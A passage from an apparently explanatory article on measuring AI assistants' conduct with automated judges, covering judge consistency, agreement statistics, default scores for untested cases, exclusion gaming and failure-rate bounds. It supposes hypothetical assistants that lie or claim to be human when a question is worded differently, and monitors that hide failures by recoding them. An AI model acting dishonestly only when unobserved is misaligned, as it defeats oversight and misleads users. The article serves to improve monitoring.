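The affirmative and negated versions mean the same thing, and so do the conditional version and the one with an exception. A judge that interprets the rules correctly should therefore give both versions in each pair the same verdict. The instructions defined "not applicable" to include both situations that never appear in the conversation and cases that the rule itself excludes.

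Six inexpensive models from three companies, plus Claude Opus 5.5 for reference, judged 60 existing dialogues and 144 short constructed cases. With each rule in Korean and English, this took 51,744 requests. Han and Kim measured agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if each used its codes as often as it does now, but at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. These are the averages for pairs of judges from different companies, with all conversations in Korean:

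| Wording of the rule | Existing dialogues, English rule | Existing dialogues, Korean rule | Constructed cases, English rule | Constructed cases, Korean rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Negated | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Conditional | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| With an exception | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Agreement was highest for affirmative rules in every column. A single model also changed its verdict between two wordings with the same meaning in 11% to 15% of cases. In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counselor had summarized the conversation, then marked the negated Korean version of the rule as violated. The judge had understood the conversation, so a reader checking its explanation for a misunderstanding would have found none.

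Repeating the same request is a poor way to find such errors. Five of the six inexpensive models gave very similar verdicts when they judged the same case three times with the same wording. A monitor can instead ask the judge about each conversation in a sample using two equivalent wordings, and send conflicting verdicts to a person.

Judges also disagreed about whether a rule applied when clients only hinted at an exception. For example, a rule might say that the counselor should recommend professional help unless the client already has it, and a client might mention "my Tuesday sessions". A literal reader would still apply the rule, while another would infer that the client is seeing a therapist. In the 36 constructed cases of this kind, the share of verdicts following the literal reading ranged from 43% to 92% across the judges. Whoever writes a trigger should therefore specify whether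 a hint is enough to establish an exception.

These results support splitting a rule into a trigger and a requirement, each worded affirmatively, so that the judge never has to interpret "if not" or "unless" in the same step as it gives the verdict. Han and Kim did not test this approach, though.

Their study measures consistency, not accuracy. When a model contradicts itself on two equivalent rules, at least one verdict must be wrong, but without human labels nobody can tell which. The judges could also all agree and be wrong. Claude wrote all the rules and constructed cases, which may have helped the two Claude models among the six judges.

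### Checking applicability and verdicts separately

Checking whether automated judges agree with one another is a poor substitute for comparing them with people. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), automated judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels on all seven sets of ratings that used ordered scales. This may be because the original raters followed conventions that the criteria left out. Clearer criteria may not fix this, since in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) they made judges agree more with each other but not with humans.

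People therefore need to check both of the judge's decisions on a sample. They can work in the same two passes as the judge, first marking all the triggers with the replies hidden and then reading the replies.

Occasions are often rare, so a purely random sample is inefficient. Suppose the judge finds 50 honesty occasions in 1,000 conversations. People can read all 50, plus a random 200 of the 950 that the judge coded "not applicable". If they reject 10 of the 50, a fifth of the judge's occasions are false. If they find 2 missed occasions among the 200, there are probably about 10 among the 950, so the judge found 40 of about 50 real occasions. This estimate is rough because it is based on only two misses.

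Constructed pairs of conversations can test each decision more directly. To test applicability, the two conversations should differ only in what the user says, so that only one contains the trigger. Han and Kim built their cases this way, keeping the counselor's lines fixed and changing one sentence from the client. To test the verdict, the request stays the same and the reply changes. Mishra and colleagues planted nine defects this way, including a missing consent step and a false claim of success, and their judges responded to all nine. They have not yet compared the judges with human raters on ordinary calls, so the result shows only that the judges can notice these defects. They also use ordinary code to determine applicability wherever the scenario data is sufficient, and require the judge to agree.

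Another check is to replace the rule and see whether the verdict changes. Anichkov and colleagues took 300 replies that their judge had marked as violations and swapped the relevant clause for one from another profession's code. The judge changed 91% of its verdicts to "not violated", which is good evidence that it was reading the clause and not just reacting to suspicious replies. "Not applicable" was not an option on this question, but a judge with all five verdict codes should choose it when the new clause has nothing to do with the request.

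The people who check the judge should not see its verdicts, which could influence their own. Anichkov and colleagues hid the verdicts and fixed the judge's instructions before collecting any human labels. If a monitor rewrites the instructions after seeing the disagreements, the new version needs to be tested on new conversations, or the measured agreement will be too high.

The judge also needs to be checked on each value separately, because overall agreement with human raters can be high even when agreement on one value is low. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared a panel of three AI judges with human raters on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Overall kappa was 0.74, but it ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 for individual criteria.

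### How "not applicable" changes the agreement figure

Suppose people have time to read all 1,000 conversations in the honesty example. This table compares their codes with the judge's:

| | Judge: not applicable | Judge: pass | Judge: fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: not applicable | 940 | 10 | 0 |
| People: pass | 8 | 30 | 4 |
| People: fail | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The same codes produce very different kappas, depending on what happens to "not applicable":

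| Comparison | Conversations | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not applicable" kept as a third category | 1,000 | 97.2% | 0.71 |
| "Not applicable" merged with "pass" | 1,000 | 99.0% | 0.28 |
| Only whether there was an occasion | 1,000 | 98.0% | 0.79 |
| "Not applicable" dropped, leaving pass or fail | 40 | 80.0% | 0.22 |

The judge caught two of the eight failures that the people found. The agreement in the first row makes the judge look better than this because most of it comes from recognizing conversations that had nothing to do with honesty. The pass rates don't reveal the problem either, because the judge's 88% is close to the people's 84%.

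The choice matters less when the codes are more evenly balanced. When Han and Kim merged "not applicable" with "met", average kappa between companies fell only from 0.75 to 0.72 for English rules and from 0.69 to 0.66 for Korean ones.

Kappa can be very low when one code dominates, even if two raters almost always agree. For this reason, Anichkov and colleagues relied mainly on Gwet's AC1, a related statistic that estimates chance agreement differently. In one of their comparisons, AC1 was 0.98 while kappa was 0.55. But for the 40 conversations in the last row above, AC1 would be 0.73, which makes a judge that misses most failures look fairly good. It is better to publish the table of counts along with either statistic.

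Unscored conversations need different handling because they contain no decision to compare. In *Kappa Coefficients for Missing Data*, de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2019) found through simulations that treating missing ratings as an ordinary category heavily biased kappa. They recommend dropping cases with a missing rating if the gaps are either completely random or related to what the missing ratings would have been. This advice fits "unscored" but not "not applicable", which is a decision the judge can get wrong.

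"Indeterminate" is harder to interpret, since the evidence may really be inadequate or the judge may have chosen the code too readily. Medical researchers have faced the same problem with cases that a rater calls "unassessable", and *An investigation into the avoidability of adverse drug reactions* estimates agreement both with and without them. A monitor can do the same, and have people reread the conversations that only one side coded as indeterminate.

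## Adding up scores when some values were not tested

Once every conversation has a code, the next step is to combine each month's codes into one figure. The "not applicable" conversations matter most here because there are so many of them, at least 900 out of 1,000 in each month of the honesty example. Averaging functions need a number in every row, so people often enter a fixed default, such as 0, 1 or the midpoint of the scale, wherever there is no verdict. Most of the numbers being averaged are then defaults.

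### What a default does to the average

Let q be the occasion rate, r the conditional pass rate and d the default. A pass scores 1, a fail scores 0, and every occasion has a verdict. A share q of the conversations then averages r, and the remaining share, 1 − q, scores d:

average = qr + (1 − q)d.

The same formula can be written as

average = d + q(r − d).

The second version separates two effects. If users bring more or fewer occasions, the average moves by (r − d) times the change in q, so the mix of requests affects the average unless d equals r. If the assistant's conduct changes, the average moves by q times the change in r, whatever the default is, so when q is small, even a large change in conduct barely moves the average.

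Here are the three months of the honesty example under three defaults:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasion rate (q) | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| Conditional pass rate (r) | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Average with d = 0 | 9.0% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| Average with d = 1 | 99.0% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Average with d = 0.5 | 54.0% | 51.6% | 50.8% |

With d = 0, the average falls by more than half in the second month, which is a false alarm because the pass rate hasn't changed. The real decline a month later lowers the average by only 0.8 points, so anyone watching the chart would investigate the wrong month.

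With d = 1, the second month looks like a slight improvement, and the third month is only 0.2 points below the first, so few people would notice the failure. Setting d to the midpoint also produces a false alarm in the second month, with a drop three times the size of the real decline that follows.

The second formula also shows how easily a change in requests can look like a change in conduct. Starting from month 2, a 20-point fall in the pass rate lowers the average by 0.8 points. The average drops by the same amount if the occasion rate instead falls from 4% to about 3.1% with d = 0, falls to 2% with d = 0.5, or rises to 12% with d = 1.

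Collecting more conversations doesn't help, because the error isn't random noise. With a million conversations a month and the same rates, the averages would be the same. A moving average would only spread the error over several months.

Setting the default d to the first month's r of 90% removes the false alarm, since the average is then 90% in both of the first two months. But it also hides most of the 20-point decline in the third month, when the average falls by only 0.8 points, to 89.2%. To keep d equal to r, the monitor would have to measure r every month, which would make the default unnecessary.

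Defaults can also reverse a comparison between systems. Suppose honesty comes up in 5% of a coding assistant's conversations, and the assistant passes in 60% of those. Suppose it comes up in 20% of an advice assistant's conversations, and that assistant passes in 85% of those. With d = 1, the coding assistant scores 98% and the advice assistant 97%, even though the coding assistant is less honest when tested, because more of its conversations get the default score.

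### Defaults inside a rubric

Evaluators often score each reply against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and let software add up the points. The software needs a rule for criteria that the judge couldn't assess, and that rule is also a default.

For example, a user asks for a summary of two reports, and the second one doesn't open. The log breaks off after the summary of the first. The rubric gives 6 points for summarizing the first report correctly and 4 for telling the user that the second didn't open, and it deducts 3 for inventing the second report's contents. The judge can confirm only the first criterion. The score is the points earned divided by the 10 points available, and there are at least four ways to calculate it:

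| Rule | Treatment of the two unassessed criteria | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | Removes them from the points earned and the points available | 6 / 6 | 1.00 |
| Zero | Adds and deducts nothing, but keeps all 10 points available | 6 / 10 | 0.60 |
| Partial | Counts half of each, including half of the deduction | (6 + 2 − 1.5) / 10 | 0.65 |
| Fail | Assumes the worst about both | (6 − 3) / 10 | 0.30 |

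Scoring an untested value as zero differs from scoring it as a fail whenever a rubric contains deductions. If it is scored as zero, a reply that may have invented a whole report loses no points for doing so.

Skipping both criteria would be correct if both reports had opened normally, because neither criterion would apply. Here both apply but the log is incomplete, so a perfect score is misleading. A single rule for everything the judge leaves blank would get one of these cases wrong, which is a practical reason to keep "not applicable" and "indeterminate" separate until the points are added up.

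Skipping can also leave no criteria to score, which makes the formula zero divided by zero. The software should then return no score, because a 0 would make a conversation that tested nothing look like a complete failure.

A rubric with only deductions has the opposite problem. Rubrics for harmlessness often look like this, because they list things the assistant must not do. With no points to earn, the natural approach is to start at 1 and subtract for each violation. A conversation about a recipe then scores 1.00, which sets d = 1 without anyone having chosen that value.

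*Rubricon* (2026), a system that writes and refines rubrics automatically, prompts a model to look for criteria that a weak, evasive response could pass. The prompt includes the warning that with a prohibition "a response that says nothing automatically passes". Rubricon would replace "Does not fabricate data" with a criterion that the response uses the specific values provided in the prompt it answers. It still allows prohibitions where negative wording is the only sensible way to test correctness.

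Rewording a prohibition as a requirement helps when the task calls for the response to do something, but it can change what the criterion tests. For example, a response can use every value in the prompt and still invent another one. For values such as harmlessness, it is usually simpler to keep the prohibition and apply it only where its trigger occurs.

### A retraction over blanks

Historians and anthropologists have argued publicly about this kind of default. In a 2019 Letter in *Nature*, a group led by the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse used Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological evidence, to study whether belief in moralizing gods, who punish people for wronging one another, helped societies grow large. The group concluded that such gods appeared only after societies had reached about a million people.

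*Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, by Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, found that the databank listed 490 of its 801 data points on moralizing gods (61%) as "unknown", meaning nobody knows what people in that place and century believed. The analysis code changed all of them to "absent", and the Letter's description of its methods didn't mention this.

The blanks were concentrated in smaller societies without writing, where beliefs leave little trace. In the formula, q is the share of data points with a known answer, and d is 0. Since q rises as societies grow and begin to keep written records, the average rises too, even if belief stays the same. In Hawaii, for example, moralizing gods first appeared in the data when Europeans arrived and wrote the beliefs down.

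Only one data point in the databank recorded a known absence of moralizing gods before their first known presence in the same region, and historians dispute it. When Beheim and colleagues moved each first appearance back by one century, the smallest unit of time in the data, the main result reversed, and moralizing gods came before the steep rise in social complexity. They also tried leaving out the unknown points and two other standard ways of handling them. Each time, moralizing gods became likely in societies much smaller than a million people.

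Dropping the blanks leaves this reanalysis with very little evidence about societies without moralizing gods. Missing data and "absent" almost entirely coincided in the recoded dataset (correlation 0.97), which implies that only about a dozen of the 311 known points were absences. The reanalysis shows convincingly that the original result depended on the default, but it is weaker evidence about when these beliefs began.

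Whitehouse's group initially defended the recoding, arguing that what mattered was whether there was direct evidence of the beliefs, but they later retracted the Letter. In the retraction notice, which Retraction Watch reproduced in 2021, they accepted that they should have labeled the relevant points "absent" or "inferred absent" in the dataset, instead of converting blanks to zeros during the analysis. Explicit labels would have let other historians challenge each inference. Beheim told Retraction Watch that he objected less to the conclusion than to the lack of transparency about how much data was missing.

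The original conclusion may be right. *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues, 2022) corrected the handling of missing data, expanded the databank and used a more direct statistical test of cause and effect. It again found that the largest increases in social complexity came before moralizing gods. This supports the original claim but doesn't justify the original method, because a default value can produce a correct answer by luck.

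When a record doesn't mention something, that is sometimes good evidence that it was absent. Beheim and colleagues point to earlier research that inferred a society had no moralizing gods only where a detailed account of its religion existed and didn't mention them. Under a similar rule for an assistant's replies, not mentioning a missing file counts as a failure only if a file was missing.

### When a default is the right choice

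Counting blanks as passes is correct when measuring how much harm occurs per conversation, because nobody is deceived in a conversation that doesn't test honesty, such as a recipe request. With d = 1, the average is one minus the failures per conversation, so the 99.0%, 99.6% and 98.8% in the table correspond to 10, 4 and 12 dishonest replies per 1,000 conversations.

Labeling the same number "honesty: 99%" will mislead most readers, who will take it to mean that the assistant is honest 99% of the time when honesty is called for. "Ten dishonest replies per 1,000 conversations" gives the same information and is much harder to misread.

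Counting blanks as fails makes sense when the question is what the system has demonstrated. A learner who never attempts a required maneuver on a driving test hasn't shown that they can do it. Suppose a hospital requires an assistant to pass in 20 specified situations before it may talk to patients. If the assistant passes 15, fails 1 and never faces the other 4, it has met 75% of the requirements. Its conditional pass rate of 94% (15 of 16) would be a poor reason to approve it, because that rate leaves out the 4 untested situations.

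This works because the hospital has a fixed list and can fill the gaps by running the other four tests. In ordinary monitoring, users decide which situations arise, so setting d = 0 would penalize the assistant for situations that never came up. Even for the hospital, an untested value is better labeled "not yet shown" than "failed", because engineers would respond differently to the two.

A reasonable starting guess should matter less as evidence accumulates, but in the formula the midpoint does not. After 40,000 occasions in a million conversations, there is plenty of evidence about the assistant's honesty, yet 96% of the entries in the average are still the midpoint. The best argument for the midpoint is that it expresses ignorance, since one half may seem fairer than either extreme when nobody has tested a value. But a starting guess belongs in the estimate of r, where new verdicts can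 outweigh it.

Of these methods, leaving untested conversations out is the best for tracking conduct over time, because it is the only one whose score depends on conduct and not on the mix of requests. However, a month with no occasions has no figure to publish, and a month with three occasions has a very unreliable one. The figure also doesn't show how rarely the value came up, so the occasion rate should appear beside it.

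### Does leaving cases out invite gaming?

A more serious objection is that whoever decides what is "not applicable" can raise the pass rate by excluding failures. In the third month, the assistant passed 28 of its 40 honesty occasions. If someone recodes 8 of the 12 failures as "not applicable", the rate rises from 70% to 87.5% (28 of 32), and the decline almost disappears.

The same recoding would also raise the average when blanks count as passes, from 98.8% to 99.6%. It has no effect when blanks count as fails, because a failure scores zero under either code. But counting blanks as fails rewards loosening the trigger. Adding 160 easy passes would raise the d = 0 average from 2.8% to 18.8%. Every method therefore gives someone a reason to misclassify conversations, so the way to protect the scores is to control who classifies the conversations and when.

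Since 2004, family doctors in England have received payments for meeting quality targets. They could exclude patients for whom a target was unsuitable, such as those who refused treatment or didn't respond to repeated invitations. Allowing exclusions removed a financial reason to press unsuitable treatment on patients, but it also gave doctors a reason to exclude patients who were merely difficult.

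Doran, Fullwood and colleagues (2008), in *Exclusion of Patients from Pay-for-Performance Targets by English Physicians*, found that practices excluded a median of 5.3% of patients, and saw little evidence of widespread gaming. Doctors excluded patients more often from targets for treatments and their results than from targets for routine checks. This could be innocent, since there are more medical reasons to withhold a drug than to skip a blood pressure reading. But treatment targets are also harder to meet, so the pattern doesn't rule out some abuse.

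The finding is only mildly reassuring for people who monitor AI, because they exclude a far larger share of cases. If a practice excludes 5.3% of patients and meets a target for 90% of the rest, its true rate can't be below about 85%, even if every excluded patient was a failure. A monitor who excludes 960 of 1,000 conversations can hide failures much more easily. Moving 8 failures into the excluded group enlarges it by less than 1% but raises the pass rate by 17.5 points.

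Tracking the total number of exclusions is therefore not enough. A monitor also needs to set the triggers in advance and have someone with no stake in the result reread some of the excluded conversations. That person should draw more of the sample from conversations that resemble known occasions, such as those with a logged file error, because a purely random sample of 50 would probably contain none of the 8 hidden failures.

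### Combining several values

Many reports go one step further and merge all the values into a single score. Even if untested conversations are left out for each value, the merged score can bring the original problem back. Suppose a month's verdicts look like this:

| | Occasions | Passes | Conditional pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| Autonomy | 120 | 114 | 95% |
| Harmlessness | 5 | 3 | 60% |

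One method pools all the verdicts, which gives 145 passes out of 165, or 88%. Autonomy dominates this figure because it came up most often. If honesty came up 160 times the next month and nothing else changed, the pooled score would fall to 80%, even though the assistant's behavior on each value had stayed the same.

The other method averages the three pass rates, which gives 75% in both months. Jiang and colleagues use this approach for their optional overall score, averaging the domain scores rather than all the individual items. The disadvantage is that harmlessness now has a third of the weight but was tested in only five conversations, so changing one verdict there would move the overall score by almost 7 points.

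Averaging the rates also fails when a value isn't tested. If harmlessness doesn't come up the next month, the average of the other two is 82.5%, which looks like a gain of 7.5 points but comes entirely from leaving out the weakest value. When their rubric uses weights, Jiang and colleagues remove the weights of domains that don't apply and scale up the rest to sum to one. They warn that scores may not be comparable when different domains apply.

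They also advise choosing the weights before seeing any results, since someone could otherwise pick weights that favor a particular model. Serious safety errors get a separate flag, which a high overall score can't cancel. A monitor could do the same by listing any severe harm next to the overall score, however rare it was.

### Checking someone else's scores

A reader who sees "honesty: 98.8%" in a report can find out a good deal with a few questions and some arithmetic.

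The first thing to ask for is the denominators, meaning the number of conversations, occasions and verdicts for each value in each period. With these, the reader can calculate the pass rate directly. If the report gives only the average, the default and the share of untested conversations, the formula can be turned around:

r = (average − (1 − q)d) / q.

With d = 1 and 96% of conversations untested, an average of 98.8% means a pass rate of (98.8 − 96) / 4, or 70%. If the report had rounded the average to 99%, the pass rate could be anywhere from 62.5% to 87.5%.

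Recomputing the average with d = 0 and again with d = 1 is also useful. The difference between the two results is always the share of untested conversations, here 96 points. If two systems or two months switch order between the calculations, their order depends on the default and isn't good evidence about conduct.

When the scoring software is available, the quickest way to check how it handles untested values is to give it an empty transcript. If it returns 1.00 or 0.00, that number is the default, even if the documentation uses another name for it. Software that leaves out untested cases should return no score. A conversation about a recipe is a good second test because some programs reject empty input but still score irrelevant conversations.

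An empty reply should be scored differently when the situation does test a value. If the user asks for a summary of a file that didn't open and the assistant returns nothing, the software should record a failure. A score of 1.00 would mean that the rubric contains only prohibitions, which an empty reply doesn't break.

The publisher should also check that every value in an overall score came up in both periods. If one didn't, the publisher should either withhold the overall score for the period that lacks it or recalculate both scores using only the values the periods share. In the example above, the shared values, honesty and autonomy, average 82.5% in both months, so the apparent gain of 7.5 points disappears.

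## What few tests, or none, show about a disposition

If nothing tests an assistant's honesty for a month, there is no pass rate to publish, but the assistant still has some tendency to be honest or dishonest, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Philosophers call such a property a disposition. An AI system's disposition is how it would tend to act if an occasion arose, whether or not one has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), a thing never seems to need any particular actual behavior to have a disposition. So a record of behavior can be evidence about a disposition, but an empty record doesn't mean that the disposition is missing.

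### Would it be honest if asked?

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted to explain words like "soluble" using only what people can observe. His rule was that if something is put into water, it is soluble exactly when it dissolves. The rule applies only to sugar cubes that have been put into water, much as the conditional pass rate counts only tested conversations. Carnap accepted this limit, but many philosophers didn't, since a dry sugar cube is surely soluble too.

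On the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed to respond in some way to a stimulus if and only if it would respond that way if the stimulus occurred. A dry sugar cube is soluble because it would dissolve if put in water. Likewise, an assistant is disposed to disclose that it is an AI if it would do so when asked. If nobody asks, the rule "if a user asks, the assistant discloses" is vacuously true, but the assistant may still lack the disposition. A month of recipe requests doesn't show whether the assistant would disclose if asked.

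*Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) rejects the analysis and credits C.B. Martin with refuting it. In one example, a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass he is fond of, ready to cast a spell that will make it sturdy the moment anything hits it. The glass is as fragile as others of its make, yet it wouldn't break if struck. Lewis calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as someone tested it. The lack of a disposition can also be finkish. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device called an "electro-fink" that makes the wire live whenever a conductor touches it.

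A company could build something similar into an assistant by accident. Suppose its software sends every message containing "are you human?" to a second, more careful model. All the recorded answers to that question are honest, but the model that handles the rest of the conversation might claim to be human if a user worded the question differently.

A mask blocks a disposition's effect without removing the disposition. The standard example is a fragile glass in protective packing, which wouldn't break if someone struck it. A filter that deletes false claims to be human would mask a model's dishonesty. An operator's instruction never to mention outages could also mask a model's honesty.

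According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Choi and Gundersen reject these counterexamples and defend the simple analysis by describing the disposition more exactly. In their view, the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without its packing. Lewis argues instead that dispositions depend on what a thing is like inside, so two identical glasses are equally fragile even if a sorcerer guards one of them. In Lewis's revised analysis, a glass is fragile if it has an internal property that, together with the blow, would cause it to break, provided the glass kept that property long enough. This handles the sorcerer, whose spell removes the property. But the packed glass keeps its structure and still survives, so Lewis also has to specify "without the packing".

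A monitor can avoid taking sides by stating whether a claim is about the whole product or the model alone. Users care whether the product, with its filters and instructions, would be honest if asked. A company that plans to build another product on the same model needs to know how the model would act without those filters and instructions. Ordinary conversations give direct evidence only about the whole product, and a record with no questions in it gives no direct evidence about either the product or the model alone.

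People are rightly confident that a glass that has never been struck is fragile, because they have seen similar glasses break. Copies of one model with the same settings are even more alike than two glasses. If users of one company's AI help desk often ask whether they are talking to a person, its answers are good evidence of how an identical help desk would answer, even if nobody has asked it.

### Forty passes and no failures

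An assistant may be honest on most occasions but not all, so the quantity to estimate is its failure rate, the chance that it fails on a given occasion. If it is honest on all 40 occasions that test its honesty in a month, its observed failure rate is zero, but its true rate could be higher.

If the true rate is f and the occasions are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − f)^n. For 40 occasions, that chance is 67% if f is 1%, 13% if f is 5%, and 1.5% if f is 10%. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which the chance falls to 5%:

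upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 40, the upper bound is 7.2%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. The better-known rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n, which gives 7.5% here. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report complication rates of zero, but only for more than 30 cases.

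| Occasions, all passed | Exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Not usable |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

With no occasions, the bound is 100%, since every failure rate is compatible with an empty record.

The last row of the table uses all 1,000 of the month's conversations instead of the 40 occasions. The bound shrinks from 7.2% to 0.3% because the 960 conversations that couldn't have produced a failure are counted as passes. The smaller figure is a reasonable bound on failures per conversation, not per occasion, and only as long as users keep bringing the same mix of requests.

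Evaluators can also use the formula in reverse to work out how many tests they need. Cisplatin, a cancer drug, can cause permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. Carter and Woolson calculate that if seven patients take a protective treatment alongside cisplatin and none loses hearing, the rate with the treatment is below 31% at 90% confidence. An assistant would need to pass 299 tests with no failures to show with 95% confidence that it fails on less than 1% of honesty occasions. At 40 occasions a month, that would take about seven and a half months.

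The bound also depends on whether the judge would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no adverse events doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, so it recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for them. In the earlier comparison with human readers, the judge caught only two of eight honesty failures. If a judge catches a quarter of failures and reports none in 40 occasions, the upper bound on the true rate is 29%, four times the 7.2% that would apply if the judge caught every failure.

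Tests also provide less evidence when they aren't independent. Forty conversations in which one customer's script sends nearly the same question may provide little more evidence than a single test.

### Failures per demand

Safety engineers have long had to rate equipment that may stand idle for years until an emergency, such as a valve that shuts off a leaking gas pipe. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that a dangerous fault in such a system can stay hidden for a long time and does no harm until someone needs the system. Engineers therefore want to know how likely a rarely used system is to fail when it is needed, whereas for a system in constant use they want to know how often it fails.

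IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets separate failure limits for rarely used and constantly used systems. At its lowest safety level, a rarely used system may fail on at most about one demand in ten, and a constantly used one at most about once in 100,000 hours. The standard draws the line between rare and frequent use at one demand a year.

Suppose a valve faces one leak in ten years and closes properly. It has gone about 87,600 hours without an accident, but it has passed only one test, so the 95% confidence upper bound on its probability of failing when a leak occurs is still 95%. Similarly, conversations that don't test an AI's honesty don't lower the upper bound on its probability of being dishonest when tested.

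IEC 61508's "average probability of failure on demand" is easy to confuse with a failure rate per demand, but the standard defines it by how much of the time a system is unavailable. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* compares this measure with the chance of failure on each of a series of independent trials, which doesn't involve time. Software that is always ready when called has an unavailability of zero, even if it often responds wrongly. The same is true of an assistant that answers every question but lies in some of its answers. Its uptime is irrelevant to its honesty, and its conditional pass rate corresponds to the per-trial figure.

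The same chapter explains why a failure rate is meaningful even for conventional software, which fails every time it receives an input that triggers a fault. Which inputs arrive is partly a matter of chance, so when the software fails is too. Language models usually add some randomness of their own. Because the failure rate depends on the inputs, the 7.2% bound applies only to occasions like the 40 in the sample, and a month of harder questions could bring a higher rate.

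### Updating on each verdict

An upper bound is less convenient once failures appear or when evidence arrives one conversation at a time. Bayesian updating handles both cases. The monitor starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which pass rates are plausible before any verdicts are in, and updates it after each verdict.

The usual prior for a pass rate is a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). Its mean is a / (a + b), and a and b work like counts of passes and failures seen before testing. Each pass adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b. Beta(1, 1) treats every pass rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible.

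| Event | Distribution | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 2.5% to 97.5% |
| A pass | Beta(2, 1) | 67% | 16% to 99% |
| An untested conversation | Beta(2, 1) | 67% | 16% to 99% |
| A failure | Beta(2, 2) | 50% | 9% to 91% |

An untested conversation gives no evidence about the conditional pass rate r, as long as the occasion rate q doesn't depend on r. A conversation is a pass with probability qr, a failure with probability q(1 − r), and untested with probability 1 − q. Bayes' rule multiplies the plausibility of each possible r by the probability of what happened given that r. For an untested conversation, that probability is 1 − q whatever r is, so every possible r keeps its relative plausibility.

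In the second month of the honesty example, the assistant passed on 36 of 40 occasions. This updates the Beta(1, 1) prior to Beta(37, 5), which has a mean of 88% and a 95% interval from 77% to 96%. The other 960 conversations don't affect the estimate.

A prior and a default may both start at 50%, but a prior enters the average once for the value as a whole, while a default enters once for every untested conversation. Here the prior counts as two imaginary verdicts against 40 real ones, whereas a midpoint default would count 960 times.

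Publishing the mean without its interval misleads readers. A monthly report might list honesty at 88%, autonomy at 95% and harmlessness at 50%, where the 50% is only the mean of the prior because no harmlessness occasion arose. Readers will conclude that the assistant behaves dangerously half the time. An assistant that passed 20 harmlessness occasions and failed 20 would also get 50%, but with an interval from about 35% to 65%. For a value with no verdicts, "untested" is a better entry than any number. If the report must include an estimate, it should give the interval and label the estimate as an assumption.

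### How much the prior matters

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that the choice of prior matters unusually much when no failures have occurred. Priors meant to express ignorance give nearly the same result after many passes and many failures, but they diverge when there are no failures. After 40 passes out of 40, Beta(1, 1) gives a mean failure rate of 2.4% and a 95% upper bound of 7.0%, while Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common choice, gives 1.2% and about 4.7%.

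They recommend using what is already known instead. In their example, an older contrast agent (a substance that makes X-ray images clearer) causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent causes none in 167. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the new agent's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk. A prior centered on the old risk, with a 95% chance that the new risk is less than five times as high, lowers the upper bound to 0.11%. Someone monitoring a new version of an assistant could similarly start from the previous version's pass rate, but the prior should be weak enough for a few failures to overturn it, because a new version may act differently.

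Winkler and colleagues argue against always using the pessimistic bound, because it can make a danger look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 negative results in a screening program, and her parents needed to know whether this was a false alarm. Using the upper bound on the false-alarm rate gives a chance of less than 2% that she had the disorder, while using the mean of the researchers' updated distribution gives about 5%. Similarly, when a monitor's judge reports its first severe failure after thousands of clean conversations, assuming the worst about the judge's false-alarm rate makes a real failure easier to dismiss.

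### A model of tendencies

The pass rate treats every occasion as equally demanding. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use a more detailed model, which turns their bands into probabilities. A system has a single number θ for each tendency and usually succeeds on a test item if θ falls within the item's band, or interval, from l to u. The probability of success is

P = A × σ(s(θ − l)) × σ(s(u − θ)),

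where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The factor containing l falls toward zero when θ is too low, and the factor containing u does so when θ is too high. The number s controls how sharply P falls at the edges, and A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1 in the middle of the interval. If w is half the interval's width and c is a base steepness, then

s = c + e^(1/w) − 1 and A = 1 / σ(sw)².

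With these choices, P is close to one half at either edge.

One item offers a researcher a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400, or a 75.2% chance of $515. Anyone neutral or cautious about risk would take the $500, and only someone with a fairly strong taste for risk would gamble. The item's interval runs from −1 to +3 on a scale where positive numbers mean avoiding risk. GPT-4.1 assigned these intervals by reading each item alongside a written scale.

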